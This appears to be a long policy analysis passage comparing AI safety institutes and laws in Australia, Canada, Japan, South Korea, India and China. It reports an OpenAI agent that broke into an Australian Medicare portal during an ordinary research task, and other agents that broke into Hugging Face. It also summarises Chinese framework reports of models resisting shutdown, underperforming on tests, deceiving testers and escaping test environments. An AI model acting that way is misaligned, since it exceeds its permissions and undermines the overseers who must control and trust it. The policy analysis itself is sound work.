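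Husic lost his post in May 2025, and neither project continued under his successor, Tim Ayres. Officials had by then spent 15 months and nearly A$200,000 choosing members for the advisory body, and had cut almost 300 applicants to a shortlist of 12. Information Age's *Govt spent 200k on AI group before axing it*, which draws on documents released to the Senate, reports that the government later told officials to blame the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI". This explanation was weak because a government usually needs more advice when a subject changes quickly. Ministers could have argued more convincingly that full-time technical staff would keep up better than a committee.

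The opposition complained that the decision left business without a say. Hawke (2025), in *Labor silences business and panders to unions on AI*, contrasted it with Ayres's wish to have unions at the "top table". Hawke had a party interest, but the body would have given unions, companies and researchers the same official route to ministers.

### The plan of December 2025

The Australian government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. A press report, *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation*, describes a roadmap that focuses on economic benefits and offers to help "unlock" public and private data. Ministers expected AI to create jobs and improve health, education and care for older people. They also wanted more AI developed in Australia, even though they projected that data centres could use 6% of the country's electricity by the end of the decade, up from 2% in 2024. They dropped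 the ten guardrails and decided against a dedicated AI law.

Existing laws would deal with the risks instead, and each regulator would stay responsible for its own field. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, is most specific about harms people already experience, such as deepfake pornography, biased algorithms and the misuse of First Nations culture. It says much less about catastrophic risk. The government expected AI to create "new and unknown threats" to national security, and the chapter mentions a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI. It mentions artificial general intelligence once, as a future prospect for security agencies to discuss with foreign partners. The chapter sets no risk threshold and does not require developers to test anything.

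Ministers also decided to use the existing crisis framework for a major AI incident and promised to consider how AI harms fitted into it, but this proved to be a weak point within seven months.

The main new body was an Australian AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding. The department assigned it to work on both "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when somebody uses the model. For example, a model's ability to find flaws in software would be an upstream risk, and the theft of a hospital's records with its help would be a downstream harm. The institute's staff would test models, publish research, work with other countries' institutes and help Australian regulators apply the law, but they received no power over companies.

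The Australian institute has a broad remit for a small office. Britain narrowed its institute's work to the most serious risks and still employs over 100 technical staff. Australia's institute has to study frontier models and also advise regulators on fairness and transparency, and the advisory work will probably bring in more requests. But a country that builds no frontier models may gain more from people who can explain foreign test results to a bank regulator than from another team repeating the tests.

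### Mandatory rules for data centres

The government's opposition to AI legislation lasted less than eight months. In a speech on 15 July 2026, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory" (University of Sydney, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) calls this a shift from the voluntary guidance favoured in the December plan and expects a bill in early 2027.

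The duties the government set out in July had little to do with severe risk. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* would require large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of their grid connection and use water efficiently. It would also give artists and writers strong copyright protection. Ministers had decided that voluntary promises were not enough to protect household electricity bills, but had not yet decided that they were inadequate for frontier models.

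Albanese also created an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to coordinate the work. The department's *Office of AI* lists "unlock AI training in Australia" among the office's tasks, so the office that designs the rules also has to attract the industry. In a speech published by PM Transcripts, Albanese regretted that governments had not set limits on social media when they first understood its reach, and said that no government could "press pause" on AI.

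### An agent in the Medicare portal

The breach had already happened by then, but nobody in Canberra knew. On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicines during an internal OpenAI exercise entered a portal run by Services Australia, which pays health and welfare benefits (TechSpot, *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system*, 2026). The portal holds statistics on Medicare, the universal health scheme. Albanese said that the agent had reached both public and non-public data (The Information, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*).

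The direct damage seems to have been small. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any individual's records, though OpenAI was reviewing its own system. The case is worrying mainly because of the agent's task. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their maximum hacking ability, according to a notice by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency. This agent was researching medicine spending, which doesn't normally involve hacking. If the published accounts are complete, it broke in because a restricted page kept it from answering an ordinary question.

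The Australian Signals Directorate published that notice on 24 July to warn organisations about increasingly capable agents. Five weeks earlier, an agent from the same company had breached an Australian portal. According to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach only in August and reported it in September to a general email address. Services Australia received the message on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The public learned of it about two weeks later, and the government caused some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

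OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which refers to unauthorised access to government "websites" in the plural. The company promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to a parliamentary committee on AI, where Anthropic also appeared.

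The Australian government told its departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The review was sensible whatever caused the breach, because old systems are also exposed to ordinary criminals. In October the Australian Signals Directorate called AI an "unprecedented" threat. It had issued more than 4,400 warnings in the past year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Those figures mainly concern hostile governments and hackers, so they are a reason to improve defences but little evidence about AI agents that go astray by themselves.

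### What the rapid review found

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government. The government's procedures for cyber incidents were well designed for malicious attacks, but this incident had no attacker in the usual sense. Officials were slow to consider what it meant for policy because they were unsure how new the incident was. British ministers could face the same problem, since they redefined their institute's work around security.

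The reviewers made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. One is to consider requiring AI companies to report, within set deadlines, misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Another is to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. The reviewers also want the government to exchange staff with frontier developers and encourage them to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, to "maximise leverage".

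Attracting an AI laboratory to Australia may not increase the government's leverage over it. A company with offices and staff in Sydney is easier for an Australian court to reach, and its engineers are easier to question. But a government that has spent years attracting a laboratory will hesitate before prosecuting it. Staff exchanges carry less risk and would help an institute that has to learn about models it cannot build.

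EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation on reporting is only that officials consider a rule, so accepting it created no new duty. But Albanese went further the day he published the review.

### The law announced in November

On 10 November Albanese said that Australia would legislate for frontier developers and create a regulator to enforce the law. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that it could impose "significant penalties". According to Xinhua and to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers would have to:

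- assess the risks of their models
- let independent evaluators test them
- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- keep disclosing how they manage safety and security

The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) notes that hacking incidents had made the public uneasy about advanced AI. The government now had its own example of such an incident. Ministers still presented the rules partly as a way to build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

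The proposal fits the June breach better than the EU's AI Act does because it covers development. The European Commission may have to argue in court that its powers cover a model that is being tested, but an Australian regulator would not have to if Parliament enacted the announced wording.

A duty to report would have helped only partly. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 24 hours of discovering it, the notice would have come in August, about two months after the breach, because OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done. Security controls are therefore at least as important as reporting. A regulator should ask whether a developer could detect such an intrusion within hours, and check the answer by staging one.

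The law would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, including OpenAI. A foreign laboratory with no Australian customers could release an agent on the same portal without having any obligations to the regulator. The government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. This definition stays current as models improve but leaves companies near the line unsure whether they are covered. A threshold like Europe's would be clearer but would miss dangerous small models. EconoTimes reports that the government has set no date for introducing the legislation. It might go into the standards bill expected in early 2027, but until a law passes, the improvements that OpenAI has promised Australia are voluntary.

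### Canada's early lead in research

Canada took up AI policy earlier and began by funding academic research. In its March 2017 budget, the federal government committed C$125 million to a Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, run by CIFAR, a research organisation that funds scientists across universities. The money supported three institutes, in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton, and helped them recruit and keep leading researchers. The strategy's main purpose was to stop Canadian talent from moving to American companies, though it also aimed to study the economic, ethical, legal and policy implications of AI.

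This policy of promotion later helped Canada on safety, though unintentionally. Yoshua Bengio, who led the Montreal institute, became one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic risk. The policy also gave Canada a large research community to draw on when it wanted a safety institute, whereas Britain's technology department had one frontier researcher.

The Canadian government set up an Advisory Council on AI in May 2019, with Yoshua Bengio among its members. Like Britain's AI Council of the same year, it focused mostly on economic growth. Its first two working groups dealt with turning research into products and with public awareness. Britain later let its council lapse, but Canadian ministers renewed the membership of theirs in March 2025.

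### The law that lapsed

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, for the worst offences. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In November 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had changed the debate, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems.

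Critics objected that officials had written the bill without first consulting the public. They also objected that the AI and data commissioner, who would have enforced it, would have worked inside the industry ministry. That ministry also promotes AI, so the minister responsible for the sector's growth would have supervised its policing. This second objection was reasonable, but amending the law later to move the commissioner would have been easier than passing a new law from scratch.

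The bill was still in committee when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, the day Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister. It lapsed along with every other unfinished government bill. The act had spent two and a half years in Parliament without being voted down. In September 2023, the government had published a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI to cover the period before the law took effect, and the code remained in place after the bill lapsed.

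### An institute and its share of the money

Innovation minister François-Philippe Champagne launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024. In one of its two streams of work, CIFAR funds independent researchers. In the other, the National Research Council, the government's own science organisation, carries out projects that ministers and officials choose. This arrangement suits a country with strong universities and few government specialists, but professors who run their own laboratories cannot set that work aside to test a model in the two weeks before its release.

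In March 2025 the government added a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, chaired by Bengio, to advise it on AI risks. Canada then had a general council, a specialist group and an institute.

The money for the institute came from a package that Trudeau had announced in April 2024.

| Item | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Computing power for researchers and companies | 2,000 |
| Help for AI start-ups and adoption, through regional agencies | 200 |
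| Help for small and medium-sized firms | 100 |
| Training for workers whom AI may affect | 50 |
| AI safety institute | 50 |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner | 5.1 |
| **Total** | **2,405.1** |

The institute's share is 50 ÷ 2,405.1, or about 2.1%. The government announced C$40 for computing for every dollar it gave the institute. Since the same ministers made both choices at the same time, the ratio is fair evidence that they mainly wanted Canada to have its own computing power and that safety was a small addition.

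The ratio is much weaker evidence that they neglected safety. Computers cost far more than researchers, and the computing item alone is 83% of the package. Without it, the institute's share rises to about 12%. Some researchers will also use the new computers, which the table counts as promotion, for safety work. The commissioner's money also belongs under safety and would bring safety's share of the full package to 2.3%, but the office was meant to enforce an act that never passed.

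The institute's percentage share of the package also doesn't show whether C$50 million is enough. If the government had halved its spending on computers, that share would have risen to about 3.6% without adding any researchers. The C$50 million covers five years, or C$10 million a year. If a researcher costs C$250,000 a year with equipment and support, that would pay for 40 people. They could do useful research on how to monitor agents, but they would struggle to test every major model for biological, hacking and loss-of-control risks.

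### A new minister and a new strategy

Mark Carney, who followed Trudeau, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025. In June, Solomon said that Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and make sure that the economy benefited from AI. He did not plan to revive the lapsed act in full. Only three months earlier, the government had asked Bengio to lead a group on the risks of AI.

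Solomon began work on a new national strategy in September 2025 with a task force and a 30-day public consultation. One of the task force's eight themes was safe systems and public trust, and another was security. The other six were research, adoption, commercialisation, investment, skills and infrastructure. In November the federal budget added C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing, more than 18 times the institute's original funding. The programme covered severe risk, but the largest sums went to promoting AI.

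### What a council can do that an institute cannot

Only Australia replaced an advisory body with an institute, and it did so before the body had met. Like Britain after its AI Council lapsed, it gained full-time staff who can run tests but lost a group of advisers whom ministers did not employ. In December 2025, such a group could have publicly asked why the government was dropping obligations for general-purpose models.

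Neither body would have discovered the June breach, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records. An institute can study the agents a developer lets it see, and a council can recommend a reporting law, but only a legal duty would have required the company to look for the intrusion and report it. Australia's proposed regulator is therefore a better response to the breach than a larger institute or a revived council.

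Canada avoided the exchange by keeping its advisers, which costs little because most of them have other jobs. Bengio can criticise the government in a newspaper and still keep his laboratory post. But his position did not stop Solomon from shifting the emphasis towards growth. Advisers can make a minister explain such a choice, but Canada has no commissioner who could have enforced a different one, because the 2022 act failed.

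## Japan, South Korea and India: safety institutes within a policy of promotion

Japan, South Korea and India all have an AI safety institute, and all three governments say their main aim is to develop AI and spread its use. They started with promotion, whereas Canada and Australia turned towards it after proposing binding rules. Of the three, only South Korea has safety duties for frontier developers in force, and it has suspended the fines for breaching them. Japan passed a law without penalties in 2025 and began planning a stricter one in 2026. India relies on guidelines and existing law.

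### Japan's institute and its 12 ministries

The Japanese government set up its institute in February 2024, after the G7 countries had agreed on principles for AI developers in talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. The institute's secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. In 2026 IPA changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency, explaining that its work had expanded beyond promoting information technology.

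Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part in the institute's work (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under the institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, assesses projects. Murakami is also a senior executive at Sompo, an insurance group.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls the institute a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules on handling information, which makes a quick response difficult. Civil service pay also makes it hard to recruit. In March 2026 the institute had about 30 staff, some of them part-time, compared with the roughly 200 that Britain's AISI reports. The government's first AI plan, of December 2025, promised to double the institute's staff.

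Its most useful output so far is probably a free testing tool, which it released with its source code in September 2025. The institute had already published guides on what to evaluate and how to do red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies found it hard to turn this advice into tests, so the tool supplies test items and datasets that they can use on their own systems or adapt. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements.

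This helps a firm that is building a customer service assistant, but it does not test whether a new frontier model can plan a cyber-attack. The institute's March report still listed evaluating frontier AI misuse as future work. The institute had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, but a memorandum is useful for testing only if the institute has staff who can run the tests. By July 2026 its organisation chart showed three teams instead of six, including one for evaluation and research, which suggests it was moving from writing guides towards testing models.

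### A law to promote AI

Japan's AI law dates from 4 June 2025 and took full effect that September. As its title says in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), the law promotes AI research, development and use. Its purpose clause concerns people's lives and the national economy. The law lists crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to citizens' daily lives and rights as dangers, but does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. According to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, the government wants Japan to be "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

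The law created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which drafts the national AI plan and coordinates the ministries. The prime minister chairs it, and every other minister is a member. White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* describes two bodies beneath it: a council of around 40 officials, and a team of expert advisers with an academic background in AI, whom the prime minister appoints. The headquarters can request documents from any ministry, but it can only ask a company for help.

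Under Article 7 of Japan's AI law, businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, but the law does not provide for fines or orders to withdraw a model if they refuse. If a developer refused to explain why its model keeps helping people commit fraud, officials could study the case under Article 16 and give the developer guidance or advice. They could also publish information about the case, including the company's name, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

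Publicity may be enough to influence a Japanese company that depends on good relations with ministries and customers. But most frontier developers are foreign, and publicity is less likely to influence one that earns most of its money outside Japan.

### Japan reconsiders

The launch of Claude Mythos changed the Japanese government's view of the risks. On 14 July 2026, seven months after adopting its first plan, the cabinet adopted a revised one that called for stronger defences against cyber-attacks and a much more capable safety institute (Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026)). The final draft, *人工知能基本計画（案）* from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), describes the risks as "considerably more complex and serious" since the arrival of AI agents. Its chapter on governance lists autonomous cyber-attacks, failures that spread between systems, and terrorism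 with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The chapter does not mention loss of control, but it calls for technical controls on models and for sharing information in a crisis.

Promotion remained the main aim. For the period up to fiscal 2040, the draft assumes public and private investment of ¥23.1 trillion in AI for particular industries, ¥10.5 trillion in AI that controls machines such as robots, and ¥68 trillion in the chips for such systems. It also aims to keep Japan from depending too heavily on any one country or company. But it includes a mechanism to feed the institute's test results into laws, guidelines and the work of ministries, which is more useful to a small testing body than another guide would be.

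The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the AI Strategy Headquarters on 10 July that the government would review the AI law so that it could evaluate high-performance AI itself, according to 首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), a record from the prime minister's office. OpenAI had not yet disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the review did not begin as a response to it. Progress was slow at first. 首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026) records that on 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, asked for a vision of AI in daily life by the end of the year but left stronger governance to be worked out in the new year.

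The working group on the AI law moved faster. On 11 November it discussed a draft that would put legal duties on companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). A week later it had an outline that would also cover foreign companies, 日本時事新聞 reports.

| | Law of 2025 | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Any business that develops or uses AI | Providers of high-performance AI, including foreign ones |
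| Main duty | Cooperate with government measures | Take safety measures and report to the state |
| What officials can do | Study, guide, advise and publish | Also recommend changes, then order them |
| Penalties | None | For failing to report or to obey an order |

Under the restriction on penalties, a developer whose agent broke into a Japanese hospital would be fined only for failing to report the break-in or for ignoring a later order, not for the break-in itself. The European Commission can fine a developer for the original violation. Japan's approach is gentler on companies that make honest mistakes, but it gives careless ones little reason to spend money on prevention.

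By the end of November the official aim had widened beyond misuse. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by Japan's Kyodo news agency, says the amendment is meant to counter threats such as AI that behaves unexpectedly and escapes control. Companies would have to report major accidents. The summer's breaches are a likely reason for the change. The plan is still an outline, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, would have to pass it.

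If the final law defines its scope by performance rather than computing power, someone will have to measure performance. The safety institute is the obvious candidate, but it would need to be much better at testing than it was in March.

Takaichi has been more cautious abroad. At an international meeting on AI safety in France in November, she called for closer cooperation but did not sign the final document (Ziegler 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*). This is hard to reconcile with the July plan, which calls for Japan to lead the international discussion on governing high-performance AI.

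### South Korea's law and its year of grace

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research centre. The centre's engineers have long experience of networks and software, so the institute started with some technical expertise. But the centre's main job is to develop technology for Korean industry, and the science ministry that oversees it both promotes and regulates AI.

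In October 2026 the Korean institute held its first joint technical workshop with its Japanese counterpart. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 30 people took part over two days and that the Koreans presented their work on multimodal red teaming, which means attacking a model through images or sound as well as text. An attacker might, for example, put a forbidden request in a photograph of a handwritten note. The work is useful because a filter that reads only text would miss that request. However, a workshop presentation is a modest public output, and it gives outsiders no result for a named frontier model.

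South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) lists three parts of the law that bind companies: rules for "high-impact" uses, transparency requirements for generative AI, and safety duties for high-performance AI. Similar safety duties had begun in the European Union more than five months earlier, although officials called South Korea's a world first.

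Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the safety duties apply to systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations in total, ten times the EU's threshold. By the same estimate as in the EU example, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 830 billion parameters to reach it:

6 × (8.3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ operations

A developer above the line may have to do the following:

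- write and carry out a risk management plan
- protect users throughout the system's life
- report to the ministry on what it has done

A high threshold exempts small firms, which suits a government that wants more of them. But like the EU's threshold, it can miss a small, dangerous model.

Enforcement is the weakest part of South Korea's AI law. Fines go up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000 (Park, 2026). The maximum EU fine for a small developer, €15 million, is several hundred times as much. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports a grace period of at least one year for both fines and fact-finding investigations, and a support desk to help companies comply.

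The Ministry of Science and ICT justified the grace period in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* by arguing that companies needed active support while they learned their new duties. This is sensible for a start-up with no lawyers, but much less convincing for developers that can afford 10²⁶ operations, which already employ safety teams and have to meet similar duties in Europe. The government could have kept the grace period for small firms and begun investigating the largest at once. Instead, the delay covered all of summer 2026, when agents from several American companies were breaking into other organisations' systems. It could end as early as 22 January 2027, and whether the ministry extends it will show how much those incidents changed its mind.

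IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the law's weakness was deliberate. It quotes ministry documents that describe an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", and it criticises the government for renaming the law's central oversight body, the National AI Committee, the National AI Strategy Committee. The new name is weak evidence on its own, but the committee's work supports the criticism. Lee's *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three* reports that in early 2026 the committee approved an action plan for 2026 to 2028 that aims to put South Korea among the world's top three countries in AI. The committee is responsible for both meeting that target and overseeing the law.

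Even so, South Korea is ahead of Britain, Canada and Australia in having a law that gives frontier developers safety duties. A stricter minister could end the grace period without waiting years for a bill. Raising the fines would take an amendment, which is easier to pass than a new law.

### India's institute without a building

India's government announced its safety institute in January 2025. The institute has a "hub and spoke" model, in which a small centre within the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, coordinates work at universities and other partners. Vajiram IAS, a school for civil service candidates, noted that no physical institute yet existed when the government published its AI guidelines that November.

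The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) divide the work among three bodies. An AI Governance Group and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee provide strategic oversight, while the institute does safety research and checks technical claims. According to Lukmaan IAS's summary, also titled *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the group is a permanent body that coordinates policy across government, and the committee of scientists, lawyers and officials briefs the group on new risks and developments abroad. In the terms used earlier, the group is a coordinating office and the committee is an advisory body.

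The summary also lists "loss of control" among the guidelines' categories of risk, alongside bias, malicious use and national security. India therefore names a danger that Japan's plan left out of its governance chapter. But listing a risk requires no action, and the guidelines put "innovation over restraint", according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer. The explainer, published three months after the guidelines, still described the new institutions as recommendations.

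The programme's safety money has gone to university teams working on tools such as deepfake detectors. That is a reasonable choice, because faked videos already harm many people in India, and a detector built abroad may work badly in Indian languages. But this work does little to prepare the country for a model that can attack a power grid. An institute spread across universities would also struggle to test models for that ability. A cyber evaluation needs a secure computer system and a team that works together for weeks, and classified information is harder to protect on a dozen campuses than in one building.

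The guidelines leave AI risks to existing statutes, such as the Information Technology Act, according to DW. An agent like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal would test that approach. India's main hacking offence requires a dishonest or fraudulent act, which is hard to prove when nobody intended a break-in. India's cyber agency requires organisations to report incidents within six hours of noticing them, a much tighter limit than Britain plans. But the six hours start only once the organisation notices the incident, and Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion in its portal.

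### When promotion and safety support each other

Supporters of this approach argue that a government can promote AI and make it safer at the same time. Amal Mohanty, a lead author of India's guidelines, told DW that they take a "balanced, agile and flexible approach that promotes innovation and safety". Japan's institute likewise says its job is to address risks and drive innovation. The best argument for this approach is that safety testing can make customers willing to buy AI products. A hospital will not buy a diagnostic assistant that it fears will leak patients' records. If a free test shows that the assistant protects the records, the hospital and the developer both benefit from the sale. The July plan reports that Japan fell further behind growing countries in its use of AI up to 2025, so if distrust was part of the cause, safety work could help to close the gap.

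Promoting AI can also help safety. Officials who use AI every day understand its faults better than those who only read about them, and Japan is introducing a government AI system to about 180,000 staff. A country with many users is also a valuable market, which gives developers a reason to cooperate with its safety institute. If Japan or South Korea builds its own frontier models, its government will be able to question the engineers in person instead of writing to developers overseas.

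The argument works when the customer bears the risk, as the hospital does. When the harm falls on strangers, safety may require a company to delay a product that people want, and an office meant to encourage sales will find that hard to recommend. Promotion and safety are therefore compatible for leaks, errors and unreliable products, but much less so for catastrophic risk. The institutes' main outputs so far, a testing tool for businesses and work on deepfakes, mostly address risks for which the two are compatible.

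### How much weight a small institute carries

Critics would say that such institutes let a government claim to take severe risk seriously while giving up very little. Japan's institute has had to serve 12 ministries with about 30 people, South Korea's is part of a centre that develops technology, and India's is spread across campuses. None of them can make a developer hand over a model. A small technical team's concerns give an official in charge of a multi-trillion-yen investment plan little reason to slow it down.

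The criticism is fair as a description of 2025, but an institute's influence depends more on what happens to its findings than on the size of its staff. Thirty people who can show that a model helps with making a biological weapon could change national policy if the prime minister has to read their report. Japan is closest to this, because the prime minister already chairs the headquarters, the July plan would connect test results to the rules, and the November outline would let officials issue orders. If all of that becomes law, a company that ignores the institute's findings could be penalized, though the institute itself would still have no power to impose penalties.

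South Korea, by contrast, already has the duties but has chosen not to enforce them yet. Its institute could help by publishing what an adequate risk management plan looks like before the grace period ends, so that companies could not claim they didn't know what was expected. India could start with a smaller step, by having its expert committee publish the warnings it gives to the governance group, with a reply from ministers. Ministers would find it harder to ignore a warning about loss of control once the public had read it, though publication would not give the committee any power over companies.

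## China: official warnings and an association of laboratories

China also puts growth first, but its official texts describe loss of control in more detail than those of Japan, South Korea or India. A regulator checks AI services before the public can use them, mainly for political content. The body that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes has no power over companies.

Chinese policy matters abroad because Chinese companies publish leading open-weight models. AISI estimated that such models were only 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking. China also has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

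### A plan to put AI everywhere

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), describes the plan as encouraging faster AI adoption in virtually every industry and part of society until 2035. SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+”Action Plan* gives the targets as more than 70% adoption of new AI applications, including agents, by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chinese regulators now treat agents as a major source of new risk. If nearly everyone used them, a fault in a popular agent could affect much of the country at once.

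According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, the plan's governance section calls for progress on AI legislation, better security assessment and registration, and rules that vary with the level of risk. Officials could use any of these procedural measures against misuse or loss of control, but none is specific to either.

Chinese leaders deny that speed and safety conflict. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2025 that a driver on a motorway cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a briefing by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. That is sensible, but China has set much clearer targets for speeding up AI development than for making it safe.

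### What the official texts say about severe risk

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security against attackers, according to a note in CSET's translation of *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. A call for AI *anquan* may therefore concern loss of control over a model, foreign hacking or a chatbot's political answers.

The Communist Party made its most authoritative call for AI oversight in July 2024, at the Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for five years. The meeting's decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that the decision placed this goal among public safety issues such as pandemics but did not specify the risks. The official explanation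 mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. The decision is therefore good evidence that party leaders wanted oversight of AI, though only weak evidence that they had catastrophic risks in mind.

Emergency planning for AI became more explicit in April 2025, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. But guidelines on AI emergencies from September 2025 barely cover frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

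China's most detailed official account of severe AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) has published a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how the wording on loss of control changed between the first two versions. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the second version about misuse of open-source models.

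| Version | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI could lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | More attention to abuse of open-source models | This could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence; prevention becomes a governing principle |
| 3.0 (2026) | Attackers can run complex cyber-attacks with instructions in plain language | AI already shows signs of improving itself, and some models have deceived testers or escaped from tests |

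TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reported events, whereas the 2024 version described a possible future. In these reports, some models refused to shut down, and others deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test. Models also broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores, which closely matches OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. The framework warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a network, a case that Australia's crisis procedures did not cover.

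The framework also calls innovation the "first priority" and lists other countries' export controls among AI's safety risks, so a Chinese official could count an American ban on chip sales as a safety problem. The framework calls for research towards agreed rules on catastrophic risk but doesn't yet set a threshold.

None of the three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told state television that regulators can still use version 3.0 as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). If they do, companies may follow it to avoid trouble with the CAC.

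### Who has authority over a model

Several parts of the Chinese state share responsibility for AI:

- The CAC regulates online services and leads on compulsory testing.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, coordinates AI policy across government.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after the industry and has research bodies that test models.
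- TC260 writes the standards that turn general rules into tests.

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* advises American negotiators to discuss compulsory testing of frontier models with the CAC and its subordinate bodies, and broad AI policy with the planning commission.

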